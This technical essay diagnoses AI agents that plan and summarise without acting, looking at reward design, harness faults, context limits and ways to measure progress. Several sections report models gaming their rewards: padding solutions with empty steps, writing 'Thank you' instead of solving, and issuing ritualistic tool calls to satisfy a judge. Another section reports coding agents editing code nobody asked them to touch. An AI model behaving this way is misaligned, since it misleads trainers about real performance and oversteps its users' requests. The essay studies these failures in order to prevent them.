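Outcome rewards leave trainers to work out how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described as the credit-assignment problem. Such rewards are also rare on hard tasks. In a common training method, the agent attempts each task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate that this happens in (1 − *p*)^*G* of groups, where *p* is each attempt's chance of success and *G* is the number of attempts. For eight attempts, that is 66% of groups when *p* is 5% and 92% when *p* is 1%. Even if one attempt succeeds, the other seven all count as equally bad, including any that nearly finished.

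### How paying per step can reward stalling

Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 0.2 for every step that looks plausible and 1 for solving the task. An agent that solves the task in five steps receives 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2. An agent that only rewrites its plan receives more than that from the eleventh rewrite onward, and after twenty rewrites it has received 20 × 0.2 = 4 without solving the task.

The agent could earn more, 5 in total, by idling for fifteen steps and then solving the task in five. So this reward favours finishing as late as possible, and an agent that misjudges its budget won't finish. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings, while a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate.

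Trainers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor *γ* for each step of delay, but this may not help. With *γ* at 0.9, the twenty idle steps are still worth more than the five-step solution (1.76 versus 1.48).

The best-known case is much older than language models. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. At first, the cyclist was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected rewards while riding towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use the case to show that the problem doesn't only occur in contrived examples.

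### Paying for changes in the task's state

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this. The trainer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that scores how promising a state is. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), riding 40 metres closer earns 40 and riding 40 metres back loses it again, so a lap earns nothing. The same cancellation happens over any run, because each state's score appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

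[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T−1)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The sum depends only on where the run starts and ends. Suppose a coding agent has to fix two bugs, and Φ is the share of the relevant tests that pass.

| Step | Φ afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the plan | 0 | 0 |
| Fix the first bug | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Break it again by mistake | 0 | −0.5 |
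| Repair it | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fix the second bug | 1 | +0.5 |

The agent gets no reward for rewriting the plan or for breaking something in order to repair it. A good plan still increases reward indirectly by making the later fixes more likely.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* to the original reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then behaves as well as possible. Adding *F* changes this to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change. Without knowing more about the task, a trainer can't rule out that other kinds of step reward will change the best behaviour.

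The theorem requires Φ to depend on the state and not on how the agent got there. Without discounting, every run must also eventually end, and the final state must have a Φ of zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the same condition on final states for runs of limited length. In the table, the agent would therefore lose 1 when the run ended, and its real reward would be the separate one for success. The step rewards only give the agent some of the signal earlier. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for a program that controls a language model's harness, where the total with step rewards differs from the true total by a constant.

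The theorem also concerns the best possible behaviour, which training may never reach. If the outcome reward is flawed, the flaw remains even when the theorem holds.

The effect of step rewards on a language model depends heavily on what counts as the state. Φ in the table depends on tests, which a plan can't affect. But researchers often define the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, including its plans. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does this, and its step rewards add up to a model's score for the finished response. If Φ measures how good the text looks, an agent can raise it by rewriting its plan to sound more impressive. The gain is limited because Φ has a maximum, but the agent is again earning reward for readable text, with the same risk of length bias as in ordinary ratings.

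Setting the final Φ to zero would restore the guarantee even if Φ reads text. However, the agent would then have to learn that the reward for an impressive plan disappears at the end, and some trainers deliberately keep the final score.

### Empty steps in mathematics

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B on mathematics problems. The reward was 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the scores that a process reward model gave the steps.

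The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The process reward model gave each of these steps between 0.93 and 0.98, though they only name the work. Later steps included an emoji, "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which still received between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The whole solution received 146.42, far more than the reward for a correct answer.

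The way Gao and colleagues labelled steps may have contributed. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. An empty step can easily pass this test, because it doesn't stop the model from solving the problem afterwards.

They tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so most steps get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The later scores then cancel, much as they do with a potential, so the total from any step onward is that step's score.

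| Reward used to train Qwen2-1.5B | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell sharply in later passes. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat rewarding correct answers alone by less than one point. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense, the padded versions could still receive higher rewards than the originals, even with a penalty for each extra step.

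### Thinking without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a failure that looks more like a planning loop. Their process reward model, trained on human labels of individual steps, tended to score steps that discussed the problem higher than steps that tried to solve it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum of these scores as the reward, it learned to write the discussion and leave out the solution.

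They replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. These invented scores show the difference:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thinking steps, two wrong steps | 0.8, 0.8, −0.3, −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Two thinking steps only | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Eight thinking steps only | 0.8 each | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Two thinking steps, three correct steps | 0.8 each | 4.0 | 0.8 |

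If the model is scored on the sum of its step rewards, it does best by thinking for as long as possible. Using the minimum instead removes this incentive, because extra thinking no longer raises the score. But a model that thinks and then stops without solving the problem still scores as well as one that solves it.

Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before any training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The paper reports a best average of 49.3% for this method, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%, the same as training on verified answers alone. Training on the minimum was faster, though, needing about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

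At step 270 the model began scoring well in another way without solving anything, by writing replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more will follow. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the best average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the lead over verified answers alone came from one test, AMC23, so the evidence that a few verified answers keep training stable is stronger than the evidence that they add five points. Training on the sum of the step rewards still collapsed at step 25, even with verified answers.

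Verifying answers doesn't fully protect against this either. In another run, with Qwen2.5-7B and stronger step rewards, some long and highly repetitive solutions reached the right answer and earned the full reward. Training collapsed within five steps after they appeared.

### Step rewards for agents that use tools

The clearest evidence from coding agents comes from *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026). Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix software bugs, rewarding it for the final result and for completing each stage of the work. A program checked some of the conditions for completing a stage, and a model judged the rest. They separately penalized pointless tool calls, such as repeated commands.

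When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty, the agent learned to satisfy the judge with what the paper calls "ritualistic actions". It used `echo`, a command that only prints text, and repeatedly ran the same read-only commands. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalty. It fixed 49.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with the penalty. The untrained model fixed 44.0%, so training with the flawed step rewards still improved the agent. Wang and colleagues never gave stage rewards for planning. The agent wrote its plan first, and its reward for that text depended only on whether it fixed the bug.

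Hu and colleagues applied the idea of a potential to long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a company's damaged sales database. They generated each task from a hidden correct version, so a program could compare the agent's files with that version after every turn. An untouched workspace scores 0 and a finished one scores 1. The score falls if the agent destroys completed work, but what the agent writes about its progress does not affect it.

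They depart from the theorem by keeping the final potential, which gives a run

*reward* = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(*final files*).

A failed run can score at most 0.25 and a successful one scores 1.25, so finishing always scores higher than stopping partway. Failed runs can now receive different rewards, so the model can learn from them. In one group of eight attempts that would all have scored zero on outcome alone, one agent had rebuilt the whole database but never submitted it.

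Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent with Φ itself after every turn instead of the change in Φ. Under that rule, an agent that reaches 0.8 and then idles for twenty turns collects another 16 in reward. Runs got longer, and more of them used up the context window before submitting. The average score for Qwen3.5-9B was still 0.29 with either method, up from 0.25 with no training. The best of five attempts reached 0.40 when the reward was the change in Φ and 0.35 when it was Φ itself. The two versions also differed in how they credited earlier steps, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole gap.

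Small bonuses for steps can also have the opposite effect and discourage those steps. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained airline customer-service agents and gave them a reward of 0.3 for each tool call that only looked something up. Qwen3-30B-A3B then succeeded on 54% of tasks, compared with 68% when they rewarded only the outcome. In failed runs, the penalty for failing outweighed the bonus, so training discouraged lookups the agent needed. The paper also attributes about 70% of the gap to a difference in learning rate, so the rewards explain only a minority of it.

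The researchers checked the bonus for lookups and found that lookups were almost equally common in successful and failed runs (50.1% and 50.0%), so rewarding them couldn't help the agent tell good work from bad. After the researchers set that reward to zero and recalibrated the others, the success rate rose to 69.5%.

In one of the researchers' examples, a Qwen model went into a summarizing loop before they trained it with step rewards. It spent 56 turns and 27 minutes on a request to cancel flights, summarized the same findings several times, and got the cancellation wrong. After the training, it finished correctly in 28 turns. Since the loop appeared before the training, the researchers' step rewards didn't cause it.

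Another option is to reward steps only when the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) did this for a model that uses search tools to judge long answers. Without that condition the model searched too much, and with only an outcome reward it searched too little. *MUA-RL* (2025) drops step rewards, partly to prevent this kind of gaming. By contrast, *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) suggests that a model could score each step for behaviours such as planning and reflection rather than for accuracy. That would reward an agent directly for planning, even if it never acted.

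### How far the mathematics results carry over

In any task, if idle steps earn a positive reward and nothing cancels it, a model can increase its total reward by taking more of them. Agents have more opportunity to exploit this than models solving mathematics problems because their runs are longer.

The models' behaviour is less certain to carry over to agents. Gao and Cheng describe failures in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, whose solutions were entirely text. An agent's steps can also change files and databases, which gives trainers something better to score than wording. Process reward models may transfer badly too. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that they often fail to generalize to new tasks or environments, and that they are hardest to build for the agents that most need them.

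Step rewards are also unlikely to explain the behavior of some well-known models. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts when they trained R1. R1 still overthought in Zhou and colleagues' tests. According to Wang and colleagues, more recent open models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, were trained mainly with outcome rewards.

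Someone who trains an agent can adapt Gao and colleagues' padding test to check whether the reward scheme rewards the agent for stalling. They take a successful run, insert ten copies of its plan and recalculate the total reward. If the total goes up, the scheme rewards stalling. People who only run the agent usually can't do this test because they can't see how its developer rewarded it.

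## Tracing the cause to tools, context and instructions

Operators usually can't retrain an agent, but they can change its tools, history and instructions. A fault in any of these can make an agent write instead of acting, even if its training was sound. These causes are easier to test than a hidden reward, because an operator can change one and rerun the task.

### When an announcement ends the run

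In Codex, Bolin explains, a message without a tool call ends the turn, and Anthropic's documentation gives the same rule for its own agent software. So if the model writes "I'll update the checkout code first, then the refunds" without including a tool call, the harness treats the announcement as the final answer. The model might have made the edit in its next response, but the harness never requests one. If the user types "continue" and gets another announcement, the log fills with plans and looks like a planning loop.

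OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers adapting their own harness to remove requests for an upfront plan, opening messages or status updates, because these can make the model "stop abruptly" before the work is complete. The guide doesn't explain why this happens, but the ending rule is a likely cause. A request for a plan makes the agent more likely to send a message without a tool call at the start, when it has done almost nothing.

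The same guide relaxes this advice for GPT-5.3-Codex and later models. In earlier Codex models, the system generated progress updates, and developers couldn't usefully prompt for them. Developers can prompt GPT-5.3-Codex for updates, and OpenAI has tuned it to give a short plan before its first tool call and an update at least every six steps or ten tool calls. Regular one-line updates in this model's logs are therefore normal and don't indicate a summarizing loop.

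To prevent early stops, OpenAI also added a label called `phase` that marks a message as either commentary or the final answer. The harness has to store the label and send it back with the history, and OpenAI warns that performance gets significantly worse if it doesn't. OpenAI's later guidance for GPT-5.5 still tells developers of long-running agents to check that this happens, so losing the labels may cause problems with newer models too.

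In the log, this problem appears as a message about future work, with no tool call, no error and plenty of budget left. One test is to restore the run to that point several times and send only the word "continue". If the agent starts working in most of the reruns, the ending rule was probably the cause. Recording why a run stopped also helps. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent distinguishes a signal that the agent has stopped processing from a signal that the task is complete. If only the first is recorded, a reader can't tell whether the agent finished the job or just said what it would do next.

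### When the agent has trouble acting

Some of what looks like overthinking is probably trouble issuing actions. When Cuadron and colleagues gave o1 native function calling and kept its reasoning effort the same, its overthinking score fell by more than half and it fixed many more bugs. A new way of submitting commands should have made little difference if the only problem were a tendency to reason too much.

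This evidence comes from one model, though, and the interface may also affect how the model behaves. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that explicit training in interaction matters. A model that has practised with structured calls may have learned when to act as well as how to format the request.

Newer models still benefit from familiar tools. OpenAI strongly recommends its own file-editing tool for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model trained on that tool's format. Developers can replace terminal commands with separate tools, but OpenAI gets the best results when the names, inputs and outputs resemble those of the original commands. Search and memory tools can also work, but they take more tuning.

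An interface problem often leaves malformed tool calls in the raw log, like those DeepSeek-R1 made in the study by Liu and colleagues. A quick check is to ask the agent to add one line to an empty file. If it struggles with that, a better plan for the payment migration won't help. A fuller test is to change only the format of the tool calls and keep the model, task and instructions the same.

A missing tool or permission has a similar effect, as in the thread on OpenAI's forum. Suppose the payment agent can read the shop's settings but can't change them. It gets a permission error, writes a plan for changing the settings, and then writes a more detailed plan. The error just before the first plan suggests the cause, which a person can confirm by trying the same change from the agent's account.

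Sometimes the log doesn't show the error. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of an agent-hosting service that ran the harness in the same container (an isolated computing environment) as the agent's commands. Engineers could see only a stream of events, where a harness bug, lost network data and a crashed container all looked the same. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, so a container crash now reaches the model as a failed tool call, which the model can retry. Before concluding that an agent is reluctant to act, it's worth breaking a tool on purpose to check that the failure reaches both the log and the model.

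### When the agent misjudges its remaining room

A context window can affect an agent's behaviour before it is full. Cognition saw this when it moved its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the new model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its score on complete tasks by 12%. But the model behaved so differently, including in how it managed its context window, that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design.

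Cognition gave the details in a longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. According to Kellogg's *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, the post describes a model that tracks its context length, summarizes aggressively near the end of its context window and writes its thoughts and observations into files. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, adds that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it seemed to be running out of context. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition's remedy involved turning on a test version with a million-token window.

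Saving notes and wrapping up are reasonable when the context window is almost full, but when there is plenty of room left, they produce summaries and unfinished work. So an agent can seem to be in a summarizing loop because it has the wrong number for its remaining space.

In an engineering post on harnesses for long-running apps, Anthropic reports the same early finishes in Sonnet 4.5 and calls the behaviour "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't fix it, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Anthropic therefore used context resets, which start a new agent with an empty context window and a handoff note about the current state and next steps. The behaviour largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, and Anthropic removed the resets. AI Engineer's notes on an Anthropic talk report that resets left in place for Opus 4.5 added delay and sometimes wrongly discarded cached context.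 With newer Claude models, the resets may be more likely to cause problems than the early finishes.

If the context window is the cause, summaries and closing remarks should cluster at high token counts, whatever stage the task has reached. One test is to restore a run from just before the first premature summary and continue it in a larger context window. If the agent keeps working, it had probably misjudged how much context it had left. Resetting the context is a less precise test because it also removes everything else in the history.

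### When earlier mistakes lead to more

The content of the history matters as well as its length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do the first step almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main comparison, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

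Long runs can fail through ordinary bad luck. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p*^*t*. For *p* = 99%, that chance falls to one half after

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps.

But the models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which this formula doesn't allow for.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With error-free histories, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones they made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and larger models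 were no less prone to it. They suspect it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text.

Reasoning seems to help a lot. The versions of Qwen3 that think before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most agents now run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem for them, but Qwen3 was the only model family tested this way with thinking turned on.

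The same problem may also occur in more realistic agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that self-conditioning resembled 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% on the household tasks in ALFWorld. In one web shop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough judgments, and the experiment itself tested arithmetic errors, not plans.

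Self-conditioning should appear in a log as a mistake rate that rises after the first few mistakes instead of staying steady. An investigator can test for this by copying the run, correcting the early mistakes in one copy and continuing both. Telling the agent to check its own work is a weaker test. When researchers tried that, Gemma 3 models improved at first but used up their context sooner, and Qwen3's thinking models often made errors in the check itself.

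Showing the models only their most recent turns reduced self-conditioning in this task. But in *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic points out that it's hard to know which tokens later turns will need, and that a harness can recover discarded messages only if it stored them elsewhere.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in how Claude Code managed context. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the harness then kept clearing it at every turn. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 continued working, but increasingly without the reasons for their earlier edits and tool calls. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug about two weeks later.

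Qwen3's thinking models also worked without their earlier reasoning, apparently with no harm. The task probably explains the difference. A running total contains everything needed for the next addition, but an edited file often doesn't show why the agent edited it. If an agent starts rereading files or rebuilding its plan soon after compaction or a long pause, restoring the deleted passage and rerunning from there can show whether the deletion caused the behavior.

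### When the agent misreads the situation

An agent can also waste time on a problem that doesn't exist, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the AI Village when it mistook its own misclicks for bugs. In a similar failure, one of the types that Sinha and colleagues link to self-conditioning, the agent correctly notices that something failed but blames the wrong cause, which misdirects its later plans. A bug report that gives no way to reproduce the bug is a warning sign. A person can check the report by clicking the same button and, if it works, delete the false explanation from the agent's memory before the next run.

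An agent with a vague goal, like those in the AI Village, often moves from one reasonable-looking document to another without any event that would count as finishing. One way to test for this problem is to give the same agent a checkable version of the goal, such as "send the eligibility tool to 20 charities and record each reply" instead of "reduce global poverty", and keep the rest of the setup unchanged. If the agent now takes the necessary steps, the wording of the goal was probably at fault.

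Sometimes an agent writes plans because of an instruction that the person running it may not know about. Codex automatically collects files named `AGENTS.md` from the user's settings folder and the project's folders, and adds them to the history before the user's request. OpenAI trained the model to follow the instructions in these files closely. Someone else could have added a request for a detailed plan to one of them months ago. The person running the agent can find such a request by reading the full prompt the model received, then remove it and rerun the task to check whether it caused the planning.

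Removing requests for plans doesn't always help. When an Anthropic engineer tried a harness without its separate planning agent, the coding agent started building straight away and produced an app with fewer features. The engineer kept the planner, even with Opus 4.6. It is therefore useful to check whether a particular request for a plan helps or hurts in the setup being investigated.

Old notes in code can also act as unintended instructions. Programmers often mark unfinished work with a TODO comment that gives the number of a bug report, and leave the comment in after someone has fixed the bug. *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) measured how often such comments diverted coding agents at Google, using data from thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of agent steps. The paper doesn't name the models.

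Agents came across at least one of these comments in 13% of the sessions in which they read files. They ignored the comment in 94% of encounters and took some action on the bug in the other 6%. In 83% of the cases where they acted, the developer hadn't asked them to. Agents therefore took unrequested action on these bugs in roughly 0.6% of file-reading sessions.

About 41% of the unprompted detours concerned bugs that were already closed. Another 57% concerned open bugs, and in these the agents usually only looked up the report but edited code 39% of the time. Unlike planning loops, many detours therefore involved real actions unrelated to the request.

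Sessions with an unprompted detour had 70% more steps, 77% more tokens and 105% more waiting time. Saccone and Garikapati adjusted for the developer, the type of task, the complexity of the code and several other factors. Some of the extra time may still come from difficult investigations, which take longer anyway and give an agent more reason to look up old bugs.

This cause is fairly easy to spot, because a bug number appears in the agent's tool calls but not in the user's request. Deleting the comment and rerunning the task shows whether the comment caused the detour. Google has since used agents to remove thousands of obsolete comments, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the changes. Saccone and Garikapati don't report whether sessions became shorter afterwards.

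### Finding the cause

Several of these causes can be present together, and changing everything at once makes them hard to separate. To simplify the app-building harness, Anthropic's engineer first cut it back drastically, but the results got worse and it was difficult to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better.

The Claude Code problems were confusing for a similar reason. Along with the bug that deleted reasoning, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort and added an instruction to write less. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find.

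A reasonable order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. **The end of the run:** see whether it stopped on a message without a tool call, and let it continue.
2. **The tools:** check the raw log for errors, and try each necessary action from the agent's account.
3. **The history:** rerun from before the trouble started, with a larger window, corrected mistakes or restored information.
4. **The instructions:** clarify the goal, then remove suspicious lines from the full prompt one at a time.
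5. **The model:** run a different model in the same harness.

If only the last change helps, the model's training or ability becomes a more likely explanation. That result doesn't prove it, though, because a harness can suit one model better than another. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem how much of an agent's ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

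To find which instructions to test, OpenAI recommends asking the model after a slow response which parts of its instructions might have caused the delay. It advises doing this several times, looking for suggestions that recur, and then measuring whether changing those instructions helps. The measurement is essential because the model's explanation is a self-report and may be wrong.

Each version also needs several runs. Suppose an agent completes half its runs and a change has no effect. With five runs before the change and five after, the changed version will come out ahead by two or more completions 17% of the time. With 20 runs of each, a lead at least as large in percentage terms (eight or more completions) would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

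Comparing completion rates is better than comparing word counts, because less writing doesn't necessarily mean more progress. One of the Claude Code changes told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final response. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, it found that this instruction had lowered performance on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

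For the payment agent, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change to the original setup | Migrations completed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 20 |
| Continue after a message without a tool call | 7 of 20 |
| Allow the agent to change the shop's settings | 15 of 20 |
| Use a larger context window | 5 of 20 |
| Remove the request for an upfront plan | 8 of 20 |

The missing permission is clearly the main problem, while the other differences could easily be chance. The next step is to leave the permission in place and test the other changes again, because one cause can hide another. For example, letting the agent continue after an announcement can't help much if it still isn't allowed to make the change it announced.

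## Measuring progress without counting output

In the payment example, completion rates showed which change to the setup helped, but each rate took 20 runs and couldn't show how far a single run had got. Someone watching one agent needs a measure that works partway through the task. Output is the easiest thing to count, but an agent in a planning loop can produce plenty of it without getting closer to finishing. An agent can't pass a good checkpoint by writing another plan, though checkpoints take more work to write.

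### How to score a run

Measuring progress starts with writing down the end state, meaning what should be true when the agent has finished. For example, if an agent has to fix a shop's website that charges tax twice on discounted orders, the end state is that discounted orders have the right tax, everything that worked before still works, and the corrected code is running on the shop's test site.

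Then write checkpoints that someone can test without relying on the agent's word:

1. The agent has written a test that fails on the original code because the shop charges tax twice.
2. With the agent's changes, the owner's own sample order comes out at the right price.
3. With that fix in place, all the older tests still pass.
4. A discounted order on the test site comes out at the right price.

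*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents on long tasks, recommends defining each stage by an acceptance condition rather than by a number of turns or tool calls. One example stage is "find the bug", which isn't testable on its own because an agent can simply claim to have found it. Checkpoint 1 therefore uses a failing test, which a program can run to check the claim.

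Trying every checkpoint on the untouched project shows which ones already pass and would give the agent credit for doing nothing. The shop's older tests pass before the agent starts, so checkpoint 3 should count only once checkpoint 2 has passed. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, has a similar rule. It scores each task by the share of its conditions that pass, and counts a condition as failed if any condition it depends on fails.

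The harness or a separate program tests the checkpoints after each step. If that takes too long, it can save a copy of the files each time and test the copies later. The agent shouldn't be able to access the tests. When *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) began testing agents' work during runs, it had to isolate the grader from the agent's processes and clear its logs before the agent resumed, because hidden grading data could otherwise leak.

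Tokens used, money spent and time taken belong in separate columns. If one score combined them with progress, a failed run that used few resources could look the same as a successful run that used many.

### Partial credit and progress rate

The simplest measure is an outcome check, which gives 1 if the end state holds and 0 if it doesn't. Planning alone can't raise this score. But an agent that has fixed the tax and only needs to update the test site gets the same 0 as one that never opened the code.

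Two benchmarks from 2024 introduced measures that researchers still use in some form. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and most of the evaluators are short programs that inspect the files, websites and messages the agent leaves behind. In one task, for example, they check that the agent has downloaded a project, built it and started its server. The partial score is

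*S*_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *S*_full,

where *S*_full is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that passes three of four equal checkpoints therefore gets 0.375, and passing the fourth raises its score to 1. The formula deliberately favours finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the paper, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%, which means it earned about 48% of the available points. For spotting a stuck agent, the plain share of points is easier to read.

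Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, measured progress at every step instead of only at the end. For a task with *K* subgoals, the progress rate at step *t* is

*r*_t = the maximum, over all steps *i* up to *t*, of (1/*K*) × [*f*(*s*_i, *g*_1) + … + *f*(*s*_i, *g*_K)],

where *f*(*s*_i, *g*_k) is 1 if the state at step *i* matches subgoal *k* and 0 if it doesn't. One household task is to put a clean egg in the microwave. Its subgoals are to open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. Where a program can compare the current state with the goal directly, as with a table of data, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the subgoals.

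Because the formula takes the maximum, the progress rate never falls. An agent that fixes the tax and then breaks it again keeps the higher score. This happens in long runs. Li and colleagues found 65 runs that ended clearly below an earlier score, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position. Recording the current score alongside the best one is safer.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends the progress rate to conversations between an agent and a user. It replaces subgoals with written grading notes, and a model judges whether the agent has met them. This avoids writing a program for every task, but it brings back the weaknesses of model judges.

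### A benchmark that tests agents every half hour

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows that repeated testing can detect progress that a pass-or-fail check misses. Li and colleagues gave 15 models 77 terminal tasks, with up to three hours for each, and tested the work every 30 minutes. In 30 of the tasks, the agent sees examples of how a scientific or engineering program behaves and has to write one that behaves the same way on hidden cases. A pass-or-fail check gave an average score of 0.221 on these tasks, while a six-stage scale gave 0.653, because agents had made substantial progress on much of the work that failed the check.

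The repeated tests also roughly show how long a productive agent can go without finishing. The median successful run solved its task after 57 minutes, and 42% of the solutions came after the first hour. On the benchmark's older tasks, the average score of each model's unsuccessful runs also kept rising after the first hour. Many of the failures were therefore slow rather than stalled, though an average can hide runs that stopped making progress.

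Counting commands was much less informative. Runs with more file edits tended to score higher, and runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. But among the 800 runs that used all three hours and still failed, these counts didn't reliably show which had made more progress. This is another reason to use repetition scores to flag runs for investigation rather than to measure progress.

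Token counts were no better at measuring progress. Hunyuan hy4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each solved 15 tasks to at least 95%, but Gemini used about 48 million tokens per task and hy4 about 4 million. Measuring progress in tokens would have put Gemini far ahead. The two ran in different harnesses, so the gap doesn't only reflect the models.

### Two runs at the same bug

In an invented example, two agents try to fix the double tax. Agent A passes checkpoint 1 at step 4 by writing a failing test. It then writes three plans and a status report, rereading the same code between them, and stops at step 20. Agent B passes the four checkpoints at steps 3, 7, 9 and 12, and its last message is "Fixed."

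| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 12 |
| Tokens written | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Files created or changed | 5 | 2 |
| Checkpoints passed | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Partial credit | 0.125 | 1 |
| Tokens per checkpoint | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Steps since last progress | 16 | 0 |

Partial credit follows the formula from TheAgentCompany, with equal points for each checkpoint:

- Run A: 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125
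- Run B: 0.5 × 4/4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

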